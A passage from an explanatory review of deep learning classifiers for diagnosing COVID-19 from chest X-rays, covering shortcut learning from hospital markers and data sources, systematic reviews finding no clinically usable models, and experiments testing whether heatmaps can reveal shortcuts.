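Shortcuts were probably not the only cause. Harkness and colleagues found that only 264 of the 4,305 RSNA images labelled as pneumonia in COVIDx originally had that label. The rest showed other abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs or a mass. COVIDx also excluded abnormal X-rays from its normal class, whereas Leeds patients without pneumonia could have other diseases. The networks had therefore trained on an easier task with different definitions, and even a network without shortcuts would have performed poorly in Leeds.

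A clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps helps to explain the results. The maps came from predictions on COVIDx, where the networks did well. The review found that they tended to highlight clinically irrelevant features, commonly bones and soft tissue. In one example, DarkCovidNet correctly diagnosed COVID-19 with a probability of 0.938, but the map did not show the pattern a clinician would expect. Harkness and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 maps had this problem.

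Ozturk and colleagues had shown DarkCovidNet's maps to a radiologist, who approved of the model's output. The Leeds study shows that maps from the same design could look much less reassuring when someone reviewed hundreds of them. It does not show that the radiologist was wrong, because Harkness and colleagues trained the design on different data.

### The University of Washington audit

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington investigated which shortcuts such networks used. *Physics World*'s "Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable" reports that most teams had published instructions for building their networks but not the trained networks themselves. The same instructions can produce different networks because training involves chance. The researchers therefore began by building a network representative of dozens of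 studies and varying it slightly to produce hundreds more.

The Allen School, the university's computer science school, reports on its news page that the networks performed well on held-out images from the training sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from new hospital systems. The researchers regarded the fall as strong evidence of confounding. In their main training set, as in many published ones, an image's source perfectly predicted its label. Janizek explained that methods for reducing confounding do not work in that situation.

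The team then drew heatmaps. According to Physics World, some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School also lists the diaphragm, and says the networks used irrelevant areas sometimes in addition to the lungs and sometimes instead of them. A reader who saw only the maps that highlighted the lungs would have had a very different impression of the same networks.

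Besides heatmaps, the researchers used generative networks, which create or alter images, to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like COVID-19 X-rays and vice versa. When they ran the original networks on the altered images, the networks' predictions typically changed, so the alterations must have included features that the networks used. But a generative network can change many things at once, so this test alone does not show which change mattered.

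In a simpler and more specific edit, the researchers swapped the text markers between paired X-rays, one from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. According to Physics World, this confirmed that the networks' performance depended on the markers. Because the lungs in each image stayed the same, the swap directly tested whether the networks relied on the markers, which a red patch over a marker could only suggest. The same approach would work less well for contrast or compression, which can't be cut from one image and pasted into another.

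The team also trained networks on a second dataset, with images from a single region. They had expected less confounding, but the Allen School reports that performance again fell on outside images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues got a similar result with their two Spanish collections, while Dhont and colleagues found little or no fall when both classes came from BIMCV. Taking images from one region is evidently not enough to prevent confounding if infected and uninfected patients still come from different collections. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply images of both infected and uninfected patients.

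They also found that network design made little difference, whereas changing the data had a large effect. DeGrave thought the networks were rarely or never used clinically. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Conflicting heatmaps from the same dataset

In *POTHER*, Szczepański, Sitek and colleagues (2022) prepared the COVIDx images according to Wang and colleagues' instructions, which included cropping the top. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted laterality markers and heart monitor leads. Some of the text in the images was too close to the lungs to crop out.

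They also examined an earlier method that cuts out the lungs and classifies large patches of them. Its maps often highlighted the outline of the lungs, where the image changes sharply from grey to black. The masking was meant to remove shortcuts, but it gave the network a new feature to use.

At least five groups had now published heatmaps for networks trained on some version of COVIDx.

| Study | Heatmap method | Maps | Areas highlighted |
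|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GSInquire | Several COVID-19 cases | Mainly the lungs |
| Sadre and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Selected cases from all three classes | Typically the lungs |
| Dhont and colleagues | XRAI | Selected positive and negative cases | Often outside the lungs |
| Harkness and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 500 reviewed | Often bones and soft tissue |
| Szczepański and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Selected cases | Laterality markers and monitor leads |

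Sadre's and Szczepański's groups both applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet-50 trained on COVIDx, but one group's heatmaps mostly highlighted the lungs while the other's highlighted markers and leads. The groups used different versions of the dataset and different training settings, and chance also affects training. The difference may also come from which heatmaps each group chose to show. Critics can select bad maps as easily as developers can select good ones, and only Harkness and colleagues reviewed a large number. Janizek similarly said of the Washington audit that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

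A heatmap that highlights areas outside the lungs can give researchers something specific to test, as the text markers did in Washington, but it does not prove that a network will fail on new patients. Dhont and colleagues used XRAI, which ranks regions of an image by their influence on the output, and found that the most influential regions were often outside the lungs for every dataset. This was true even for BIMCV, although networks trained on it performed about as well on external images as on BIMCV images. Those networks may have relied on features outside the lungs that were useful in both datasets, or the maps may not have accurately shown what the networks relied on. Networks with similar scores also produced very different maps for the same X-ray.

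Szczepański and colleagues built their own network, POTHER, to avoid the faults they had found. It classifies many small patches, each 80 pixels wide on an image 1,024 pixels wide, and takes a majority vote. The centre of every patch lies within the lungs, so no patch includes a laterality marker. On the COVIDx test set, POTHER found 95% of the COVID-19 cases with no false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 90.3%.

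The POTHER paper then used heatmaps in much the same way as the papers it had criticised. POTHER's maps highlighted lung tissue, and in the printed examples its votes matched areas of visible opacity. The paper concluded from this that the network had learned signs of pneumonia. The match with opacities is some evidence for that, but the focus on lung tissue is weak evidence because the design leaves the maps little else to highlight. All of POTHER's published test results come from COVIDx, so they cannot show whether it avoided shortcuts within the lungs.

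## 2020 to 2022: what the systematic reviews found

The experiments with hidden lungs and new hospitals covered only a small share of the published networks. Several teams tried to judge the whole field by systematic review, which means searching for every paper on a subject and assessing them all by the same rules. The reviewers read the papers but did not run the networks, so they could tell whether the papers had good evidence for their claims, but usually not what a particular network had learned.

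### From 2,212 papers to 62

In March 2021, a team led by the University of Cambridge, with Michael Roberts as first author, published a review of machine learning models for COVID-19 chest imaging. The team searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing the disease from X-rays or CT scans, or for predicting how ill a patient would become.

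| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Still eligible after reading the full text | 320 |
| Documented well enough for detailed review | 62 |

The last step removed four in five of the eligible papers. The reviewers checked the deep learning papers against CLAIM (the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging), a list of details that authors should report. They excluded any paper that missed one or more of the eight items they considered essential for repeating a study, which removed 215 of the 254. Of those 215, 61% did not properly explain how the authors chose the final model, 58% how they prepared the images, and 49% how they trained the network. Gaps like these can hide shortcuts. For example, if readers don't know whether the authors cropped their X-rays, they can't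 tell whether the network was given the text in the corners.

The team then assessed the 62 remaining papers with PROBAST, the Prediction Model Risk of Bias Assessment Tool. Reviewers answer set questions in four domains and rate the risk of bias in each as low, high or unclear.

| Domain | What reviewers ask | Papers at low risk, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the patients resemble those the model is meant for? | 6 |
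| Predictors | Did the researchers define and measure the model's inputs in the same way for everyone? | 20 |
| Outcome | Did they use a sound and consistent method to decide who had the disease? | 25 |
| Analysis | Did they have enough patients, and did they test the model properly? | 10 |

A high rating in any domain makes a paper's overall risk high. Fifty-five papers had at least one high rating, and the other seven were unclear in at least one domain, so no paper had a low overall risk.

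In 48 papers, researchers used only internal validation. Thirteen teams reported external validation, but one tested its model on a merged collection without realising that the collection contained the training images. External validation was weakest in the X-ray papers. Of the 22 on diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays, only one described a test on truly external images, and that team used hand-designed features rather than a deep network.

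Most of the 62 papers were about CT, and only about 26 used X-rays. Sixteen of those used Kermany's X-rays of children as controls, commonly without mentioning the patients' ages, so more than half of the X-ray papers may have compared adults who had COVID-19 with small children who did not.

Outside researchers could do little to check the results. Thirteen papers had public code, and only seven of these also had a public trained model.

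### What "none usable" means

The Cambridge team concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because no paper combined a method described well enough to reproduce, good practice in developing the model, and enough external validation to show that it would work elsewhere. A sound network in a poorly documented paper would fail this standard, as would a network that read hospital markers. The review therefore shows that the evidence for these models was inadequate, but not that each of them used a shortcut.

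Some of the faults make shortcuts likely. The reviewers cited Maguolo and Nanni's test with the lungs blacked out as a warning about mixing data sources. They also wrote that a model trained on adults with COVID-19 and children without it merely detects children, and the university quoted Roberts making the same point. That claim goes slightly too far, because such a model could also learn some signs of disease.

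The university's announcement also overstated the main finding. It said that none of more than 300 models was suitable for detecting or diagnosing COVID-19, but the team had examined only 62 papers in detail and stated that excluding the other 258 was not a judgement on their quality.

Later researchers have sometimes read the review as a finding about shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, for example, cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic on the lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as one major reason. The experiments support that explanation for several networks and datasets. The review better supports the more modest claim that most authors had not run tests that could have found shortcuts.

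### The advice to publish heatmaps

In the same review, the Cambridge team stressed the importance of "demonstrating model interpretability with methods such as saliency maps" and called this a necessary consideration for clinical adoption. The team suggested overlaying a heatmap on the image to show the clinician which region had influenced the prediction. It also suggested linking the important features to the biology of the disease, or finding earlier patients whose illness had followed a similar course.

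This advice is mainly about helping doctors use a model, and it appears alongside firm recommendations on external validation and patient data. The team did not offer heatmaps as a replacement for either, but it also didn't say how many maps authors should publish, who should choose them, or how to check that they are faithful. Ozturk and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had already published heatmaps for networks trained on datasets in which an image's label could almost always be inferred from its source.

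Heatmaps for every test image, like those that Teixeira and colleagues combined, could expose a network that often responded to the corners of images, but probably not one that responded to contrast. No heatmap would have improved a study's ratings for participants or analysis. For example, a study that uses children as controls has the same bias with or without one.

The predictors domain of PROBAST is the only one where a heatmap might have helped. PROBAST was designed for models with a known list of inputs, such as age and temperature. A deep network learns its own features from the pixels, so the Cambridge team could not judge this domain for 38 of the 62 papers. A shortcut is an unlisted predictor, and a faithful heatmap would be a clue to where it lies in the image.

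The team also encouraged authors to test their models more directly by running them on images from before the pandemic, where every diagnosis of COVID-19 is a false positive. The images have to come from a source that was not in the model's training data. DarkCovidNet, for example, could pass on old NIH X-rays simply because it had learned to call NIH images negative.

### The few models that other reviewers favoured

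*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) was a living review, meaning one that is updated as new studies appear. It covered models based on any kind of patient data. The third update was the last to assess models that diagnose COVID-19 from images. It included 232 models, 75 of them based on medical imaging. Wynants and colleagues rated 226 of the 232 at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk.

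Researchers collected the data for 73% of the imaging models by an inappropriate or unclear method. A typical example is the non-nested case-control study, in which the infected and uninfected patients do not come from the same defined group. Combining Cohen's COVID-19 images with older NIH images is an extreme case. Epidemiologists had already named this problem and had a standard question for detecting it before researchers made heatmaps of COVID-19 networks.

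Only two of the 232 models stood out as promising, and neither was an image classifier. One estimated the chance that a person with suspected COVID-19 was infected. Its developers used data on 11,672 people and reported an AUC of 0.84 on patients from new centres. The other, the 4C Mortality Score, predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.77 in 22,361 later patients. Both still had an unclear risk of bias because one PROBAST question about the analysis was unresolved.

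By the final update, in 2022, laboratory tests were widely available, and Wynants and colleagues assessed only models that predict who will catch COVID-19 or become seriously ill. They looked at 606 new models and tests of existing ones, and rated 29 at low risk of bias. They favoured eight models:

- four QCovid models, which predict hospital admission and death in the general population
- the PRIEST score, for patients arriving at an emergency department
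- the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model, Carr's model and Xie's model, for patients already in hospital.

None of the eight models diagnoses COVID-19 from an image. The ISARIC model uses a chest X-ray for just one of its 11 inputs, whether the lungs contain abnormal patches. The PRIEST score's developers chose its inputs and listed them, so readers can see without a heatmap that it depends on age and oxygen level. The developers could still have chosen badly, but readers can dispute their choices.

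The reviewers had stopped assessing image classifiers by the final update, so its risk ratings do not show whether those classifiers had improved.

*Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19* (2021), a review from Kerman in Iran, covered 44 early imaging studies and recommended none of the models for practice. It described all the models as being at high risk of bias, although its table rates the risk as unclear for three studies. It also connected the poor ratings for analysis with a lack of interpretability, but a heatmap cannot make up for a small sample or a missing external test.

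The three teams all used PROBAST but rated its predictors domain differently. Wynants and colleagues rated every imaging model unclear, while the Kerman team rated 19 of its 44 studies at high risk. The Kerman team suggested that swab tests miss some infections, so some images may have been mislabelled, but that is a problem with the outcome rather than the predictors. PROBAST ratings are structured judgements, and the tool gave reviewers little guidance on assessing predictors in neural networks, which is the question that matters most for shortcuts.

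### Twelve mature papers

Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021) were more positive in *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*. They examined 463 papers from all of 2020, scored each original study from 0 to 1 in five categories, and used the total to grade its maturity as low, medium or high. Almost 70% of the papers had low maturity and 12 (2.7%) had high maturity. They contrasted these results with the Cambridge team's claim that no model was of potential clinical use.

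The two results are compatible because a paper can be among the best 3% and still fall short of what a hospital needs. Born and colleagues picked out the papers that met much higher standards than the rest, whereas the Cambridge team checked whether any paper met a fixed standard.

One of the 12, for example, reported an AUC of 0.95 for a network trained to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias on CT. According to Born and colleagues, the COVID-19 patients were from China and the patients with other pneumonias were from the United States. This is confounding by source, and it occurred even though the study had labels from RT-PCR tests, data from 13 sites and comparisons with radiologists.

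Most of the 12 papers also included heatmaps. Born and colleagues mentioned these alongside external tests in a passage on experimental rigour. Many weaker papers had heatmaps too, so including one is not much evidence of a study's quality.

Born and colleagues also compared papers by AI researchers with papers by clinicians. Among clinical papers on lung imaging of COVID-19, 84% were about CT and 10% about X-rays, while half of the AI papers were about X-rays. Of the AI papers, 72% focused on diagnosis and 6% on prognosis, although imaging was inconclusive for diagnosis according to radiologists' guidelines.

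The reviewers thought that the available labelled data had largely determined which task researchers chose. A team without a hospital partner could quickly download X-rays labelled "COVID-19" and "normal", but not records of which patients later needed a ventilator. Almost 70% of the papers relied on public databases, and X-ray collections were larger than CT ones. This helps explain why confounding was so common. X-ray papers had an average maturity score of 1.3 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for CT papers.

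The best X-ray diagnosis study among the 12 used data from five hospitals and 30 clinics. Its network, CV19-Net, had an AUC of 0.92, with 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity. It did better than the radiologists it was compared with, but its scores were below the near-perfect ones common on the public collections.

### A review of the explanations

In *Current limitations to identify covid-19 using artificial intelligence with chest x-ray imaging*, López-Cabrera, Orozco-Morales and colleagues (2021) examined the heatmaps themselves. They discussed 18 X-ray studies that used Grad-CAM or another explanation method. Only one of these, the University of Washington audit, also tested its networks on outside images.

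In one of the 18 studies, two radiologists examined the heatmaps and found that the network focused on areas outside the lungs about half the time. The network had separated two classes with 100% accuracy and three classes with 98%. Its developers recommended training on a much larger dataset, but this would not have removed a shortcut if the new images came from the same sources.

López-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that networks given a whole X-ray, or one cropped to a box around the lungs, often rely on areas outside the lungs, and that this is evidence of shortcuts. They also pointed out that the networks' reported performance was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of radiologists, who detected 57% to 65% of cases in two studies. The gap is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts, because the radiologists and the networks were tested on X-rays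 from different patients.

The sample of papers is a bigger weakness. López-Cabrera and Pérez-Díaz (2022) explained in a shorter Spanish version, *Inteligencia artificial explicable, una perspectiva al problema de la clasificación automática*, that they had chosen 18 articles that reflect the problem under discussion. The articles therefore show that misplaced heatmaps occurred in several studies, but not how common they were. The reviewers also largely assumed that the heatmaps were faithful, as did the researchers who had used lung-centred maps to defend their networks.

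Their stronger evidence comes from external tests. They listed five studies, including the Washington audit and the work of Ben Ahmed and colleagues. The other three gave these results.

| Model | Measure | Familiar sources | Outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | Accuracy | 93.3% | 49.8% |
| COVID-CAPS | Accuracy | 95.3% | 47.7% |
| A network given only the lungs | AUC | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Two-stage system: pneumonia | AUC | 0.97 | 0.94 |
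| Two-stage system: COVID-19 | AUC | 0.88 | 0.40 |

Wang and colleagues had audited COVID-Net with heatmaps and concluded that it did not rely on improper information. On the external test images, the network correctly identified 99.3% of infected patients but only 0.2% of uninfected ones, so it diagnosed COVID-19 in almost everyone.

The two-stage system's developers tested both stages on images from Taiwanese hospitals. The pneumonia stage did almost as well on these as on images like those it was trained on, but the COVID-19 stage did worse than chance. Poorer image quality alone would probably have hurt both stages, which suggests a problem specific to the COVID-19 label, such as the source of the images. However, telling one pneumonia from another is also a harder task.

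López-Cabrera and colleagues wanted authors to explain their models' decisions and to test the models on outside images. They called the outside test a fundamental step.

### What is known about clinical use

Born and colleagues found two systems installed in hospitals among their 12 mature papers, both for CT. One system's developers put it into 16 hospitals within four weeks and reported 97.4% sensitivity and 92.2% specificity. It failed on scans with several lesions or with artefacts from metal or movement, and neither its code nor its data were public. The other system measured how much of the lung was abnormal rather than diagnosing COVID-19. Its developers built it in ten days with fewer than 200 scans, and their hospital used it routinely. Installation alone does not show that either system benefited patients.

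It is less clear whether the hospitals that reportedly installed COVID-Net ever used it for patients. If a hospital's copy had behaved as COVID-Net did in the external test, doctors would soon have noticed that it flagged nearly every patient. They would have had more trouble noticing that a network relied on signs of the portable X-ray machine in the COVID-19 ward if it was right about most patients.

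Systematic reviewers search for publications, so they can miss systems that hospitals use. Wynants and colleagues found prediction models in clinical use that had no scientific paper, and online risk calculators launched while their papers were still under review. They also found that developers had made many published models easy to use before they were properly validated. In the third update, 72 of the 208 newly developed models of all kinds were available as practical tools, such as web calculators. The reviewers advised against routine use of any of them without external validation.

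### Objections to the reviews

The reviews were out of date when they appeared. The third update of Wynants and colleagues' review came out in February 2021, seven months after its last search, according to a BMJ notice, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis* (2021).

| Review | Last search | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kerman | 24 May 2020 | April 2021 |
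| Wynants and colleagues, third update | 1 July 2020 | February 2021 |
| Cambridge | 3 October 2020 | March 2021 |
| Born and colleagues | End of 2020 | April 2021 |
| Wynants and colleagues, final update | 17 February 2021 | July 2022 (accepted) |

These reviews cannot show whether image classifiers improved after 2020. Later experiments give some reason to doubt that they did, since Harkness and colleagues, among others, still found large drops in performance on new images in 2021.

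When Wynants and colleagues began adding only peer-reviewed papers, in their third update, they still found no model at low risk of bias. Preprints may have made the field look worse in the Cambridge team's review, because most of the papers it considered had not been peer reviewed. The team accepted that later versions of some excluded preprints might pass.

The Cambridge team's documentation filter is more open to criticism. The reviewers judged each paper only by its text, even when the missing details were available in its published code. They acknowledged that this had excluded several high-quality papers published in leading journals, including *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. The filter may have removed some of the papers Born and colleagues rated most highly.

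The filter was also stricter for deep learning than for older methods, which use measurable features that researchers choose in advance. Papers on older methods needed only 6 of 36 points on the radiomics quality score, and about 36% of them passed, compared with about 15% of deep learning papers. The 62 papers are therefore not a representative sample of the field. Since the filter favoured well-documented work, the excluded papers were probably no better on average than those included, but an exceptional model could have been among them.

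The reviewers also had to choose a minimum sample size, because PROBAST's usual rule compares the number of patients with the number of inputs, which makes little sense for a network with millions of parameters. They rated a paper at high risk on that question if it used fewer than 500 COVID-19 images in training and at low risk if it used more than 2,000. They acknowledged that dataset size does not reliably predict whether a deep network will work on new patients. Different thresholds might have changed some ratings for analysis, but 45 papers would still have been at high risk because of how their patients were selected.

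## Can a heatmap reveal a shortcut? Tests from 2020 to 2026

The systematic reviewers found that few authors had run tests that could expose a shortcut. Many had instead printed heatmaps centred on the lungs. These heatmaps are good evidence only if they accurately show which image regions the network relied on, if the printed examples are typical, and if a network using a shortcut would have produced visibly different heatmaps. Researchers have since tested these assumptions, often by training networks to use a known shortcut and then examining their heatmaps.

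### Shortcuts inside the lungs

A network can learn a great deal from a chest X-ray besides disease. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict facts about patients from their X-rays alone. The X-rays came from 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and from two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The AUCs were as follows:

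| Fact about the patient | Hospital patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aged 63 or over (60 in MIMIC-CXR) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Has a pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| Insured through Medicaid | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

Insurance isn't visible on an X-ray, and the researchers suspected that the network was estimating patients' ages. Age alone predicted Medicaid insurance as well as the network did, with an AUC of 0.70.

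Grad-CAM maps for the network that predicted sex highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades, and maps for age highlighted bones and joints. On a frontal X-ray, the breasts overlap the lower lungs and the ribs cross the lungs from top to bottom. COVID-19 also tends to affect the middle and lower lungs, near the outer edge. A coarse Grad-CAM map would therefore show much the same red patch there whether the network had responded to ground-glass opacity or to breast tissue.

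Jabbour and colleagues then tested whether networks use such facts as shortcuts. They built training sets in which one of the facts, such as the patient's sex, matched the diagnosis perfectly, and test sets without that link. The diagnosis was heart failure for the hospital patients and pneumonia for the public collections. Linking sex to the diagnosis in training lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66 for the hospital patients, from 0.78 to 0.53 for MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 for CheXpert. Performance also fell for every other fact except the pacemaker, which few patients had.

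A perfect link between a shortcut and the diagnosis is an extreme case, but some COVID-19 datasets had one. When researchers compared adults who had COVID-19 to the children in Kermany's collection, age perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

The same team also measured shortcut use without a heatmap. They calculated the AUC of a network's heart failure scores as predictions of the patient's sex, age or body mass index. A high value suggests a shortcut, wherever it is in the image. The method works only for recorded traits, but the team could use it to test a remedy. They first trained a network on pneumonia cases without such a shortcut, then froze everything except its last layer and trained that layer on the biased heart failure data. With age as the shortcut, the AUC for heart failure rose from 0.66 to 0.84, and the scores predicted age less well.

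Some shortcuts have no specific location. In another experiment, Jabbour and colleagues slightly blurred every X-ray with one of two filter strengths. A network could distinguish the two strengths with an AUC of 0.98 for the easiest pair and 0.73 for the hardest. For all but the hardest pair, networks trained on images in which the filter matched the diagnosis did significantly worse on test images without that link. Blur affects the whole image, including the lungs, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap of a network that relied on it could be brightest over the lungs. Dhont and colleagues had found a similar problem in COVID-19 networks, where a shortcut persisted after the researchers blacked out everything outside the lungs.

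Whether a feature counts as a shortcut can also depend on where doctors use the network. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia, as Jabbour and colleagues pointed out, so a network that responds to signs of age may do well at any hospital where that pattern holds but badly at one where most patients are old. Its heatmap for a given X-ray would be the same at both hospitals, so a heatmap cannot establish that a network will work elsewhere.

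### Heatmaps that follow the image

Grad-CAM passed the 2018 sanity checks, but these showed only that its maps depend to some degree on the network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured how much the maps of five other methods depend on what a network has learned and how much they depend on the test image's appearance.

The experiment used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut for telling them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no help. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version used the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on test photographs with the same imbalance to 0.79 on those where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on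 the second version scored about 0.89 on both.

The researchers then drew heatmaps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. The watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance, whichever version they had used for training. Without a watermark, the same area received about the average. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the watermark should have stood out far more for networks that had learned to use it.

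The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark area, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative during training explained at most 3%. Importance scores for watermarks were highest in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, gave similar results.

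Clark and colleagues also reversed the pixel coding, so that darker pixels had higher values. Networks trained on the reversed images performed about as well as before, but two of the five methods now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The pixel values seem to have affected those two methods' results more than anything the networks had learned.

In a second study, the researchers made brightness a shortcut for telling animals from vehicles. The networks relied on it heavily, since their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the correct label. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance they assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test photograph was, and hardly at all on how the network had been trained.

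A laterality marker on an X-ray is bright and has sharp edges, much like a watermark. If heatmaps of X-rays behave the same way, a red patch over a marker is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. Reassuring maps would have the same problem, because COVID-19 opacities are brighter than the healthy lung around them, and a method that favours bright areas could highlight them whether or not the network used them.

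The maps that highlighted the watermark in this study may have been showing a real influence on the networks. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs but only 0.85 to 0.87 on test sets that included watermarked ones, so the watermark did affect their scores. But it influenced sound networks as well as those with a shortcut, so the maps were almost useless for telling them apart. It is uncertain how far this result applies to Grad-CAM, which builds its maps from a network's late feature maps instead of assigning importance to individual pixels.

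### Agreement with radiologists

Grad-CAM generally did better than six other heatmap methods in a 2022 comparison with radiologists on CheXpert images. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as consolidation and fluid around the lungs. Three others outlined them independently, to show how closely experts agree. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap with the first group's outlines was 24% lower than the second group's. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point the second group picked. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, although for consolidation its overlap was higher than the second group's. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, does not consider such maps reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

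This comparison measured plausibility, so when a map missed a finding, the researchers could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or the network had used something else in the image. The result for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, is still relevant to shortcuts. The network detected these devices with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device in only about 36% of cases. A network that detects devices so well is probably responding at least partly to the devices themselves. If a COVID-19 network used a breathing tube as a shortcut, Grad-CAM's brightest point might likewise miss the tube in many images, and could land on the lungs.

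### Choosing which maps to print

Authors usually print a handful of heatmaps from a test set of hundreds of images. *COVID-19 Recognition Using Ensemble-CNNs in Two New Chest X-ray Databases* (2021), for example, shows five, one for each class. It reports that the network gave more attention to the infected regions in the four diseased cases.

An invented example shows how misleading a few chosen maps can be. Suppose that a network relies on a shortcut, and that only 30% of its heatmaps are centred on the lungs. Its developers draw 20 maps and want three good ones for a figure. If the maps are independent of one another, the chance that at least three are centred on the lungs is 1 minus the chance of getting none, one or two:

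1 − (0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ + 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸) ≈ 0.96

The developers can therefore almost always find three lung-centred maps for the figure. With 100 maps to choose from, they would succeed more than 99% of the time even if each map had only a 10% chance of being centred on the lungs. This doesn't require dishonesty, since an author looking for "clear" or "representative" examples may pick the same three.

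Suppose also that 90% of a sound network's maps are centred on the lungs. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the figure should persuade a reader. It is the chance of seeing the figure if the network is sound, divided by the chance of seeing it if the network relies on a shortcut. A ratio of 1 means the figure doesn't help decide between the two. The last column of the table assumes the reader initially thought both were equally likely.

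| How the three lung-centred maps came to be printed | Chance if sound | Chance if shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate that the network is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers chose them from 20 | Nearly 100% | 96% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Random choice | 73% | 2.7% | 27 | 96% |
| Random choice, but the shortcut is inside the lungs | 73% | 73% | 1 | 50% |

The same three heatmaps are strong evidence in the second row but almost worthless in the first, and a reader cannot tell from the heatmaps which row applies. The third row assumes that a network with a shortcut inside the lungs produces lung-centred heatmaps as often as a sound network does, so even 1,000 randomly chosen heatmaps would leave the reader's estimate at 50%.

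The calculation treats the maps as independent, which is probably not quite true. If all 20 X-rays came from one hospital and carried the same marker, most of the maps might look alike, and the developers could have either no good maps or many.

Authors can also choose between heatmap methods. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (2026) prints 15 maps of one network's response to a single X-ray of pneumonia. Several concentrate on a pale area in the lower lung, while others heavily highlight normal anatomy and the background. The authors describe one of the maps that concentrate on the pale area as among the "cleanest localizations". That is a judgement of plausibility, because all 15 maps come from the same network and the pictures alone do not show which is most faithful to it. If developers choose whichever method highlights the disease,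 that choice makes the network look sound before they have chosen any images.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

The most direct test is to give a network a known shortcut and see whether people can detect it from an explanation. Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 sanity checks, and three colleagues ran this test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The paper describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis on knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

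The researchers used hand X-rays, from which networks estimated how mature the bones were, along with knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class:

- a text tag reading "MGH", as if from a hospital
- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a blurred background.

To check that each network had learned the shortcut, they then added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the target class and counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they classed the network as relying on the shortcut. They classed a network as normal if none of the three signals moved more than 10% of images into any class. Few of the COVID-19 studies checked so directly what a network relied on.

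Adebayo and colleagues tested four heatmap methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They did not test Grad-CAM. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

They first asked whether the maps reveal a shortcut when the user knows what to look for. For images with the tag, they compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The table also shows this comparison for normal networks, whose maps should not resemble the ideal.

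| Method | Hands: uses tag | Hands: normal | Knees: uses tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

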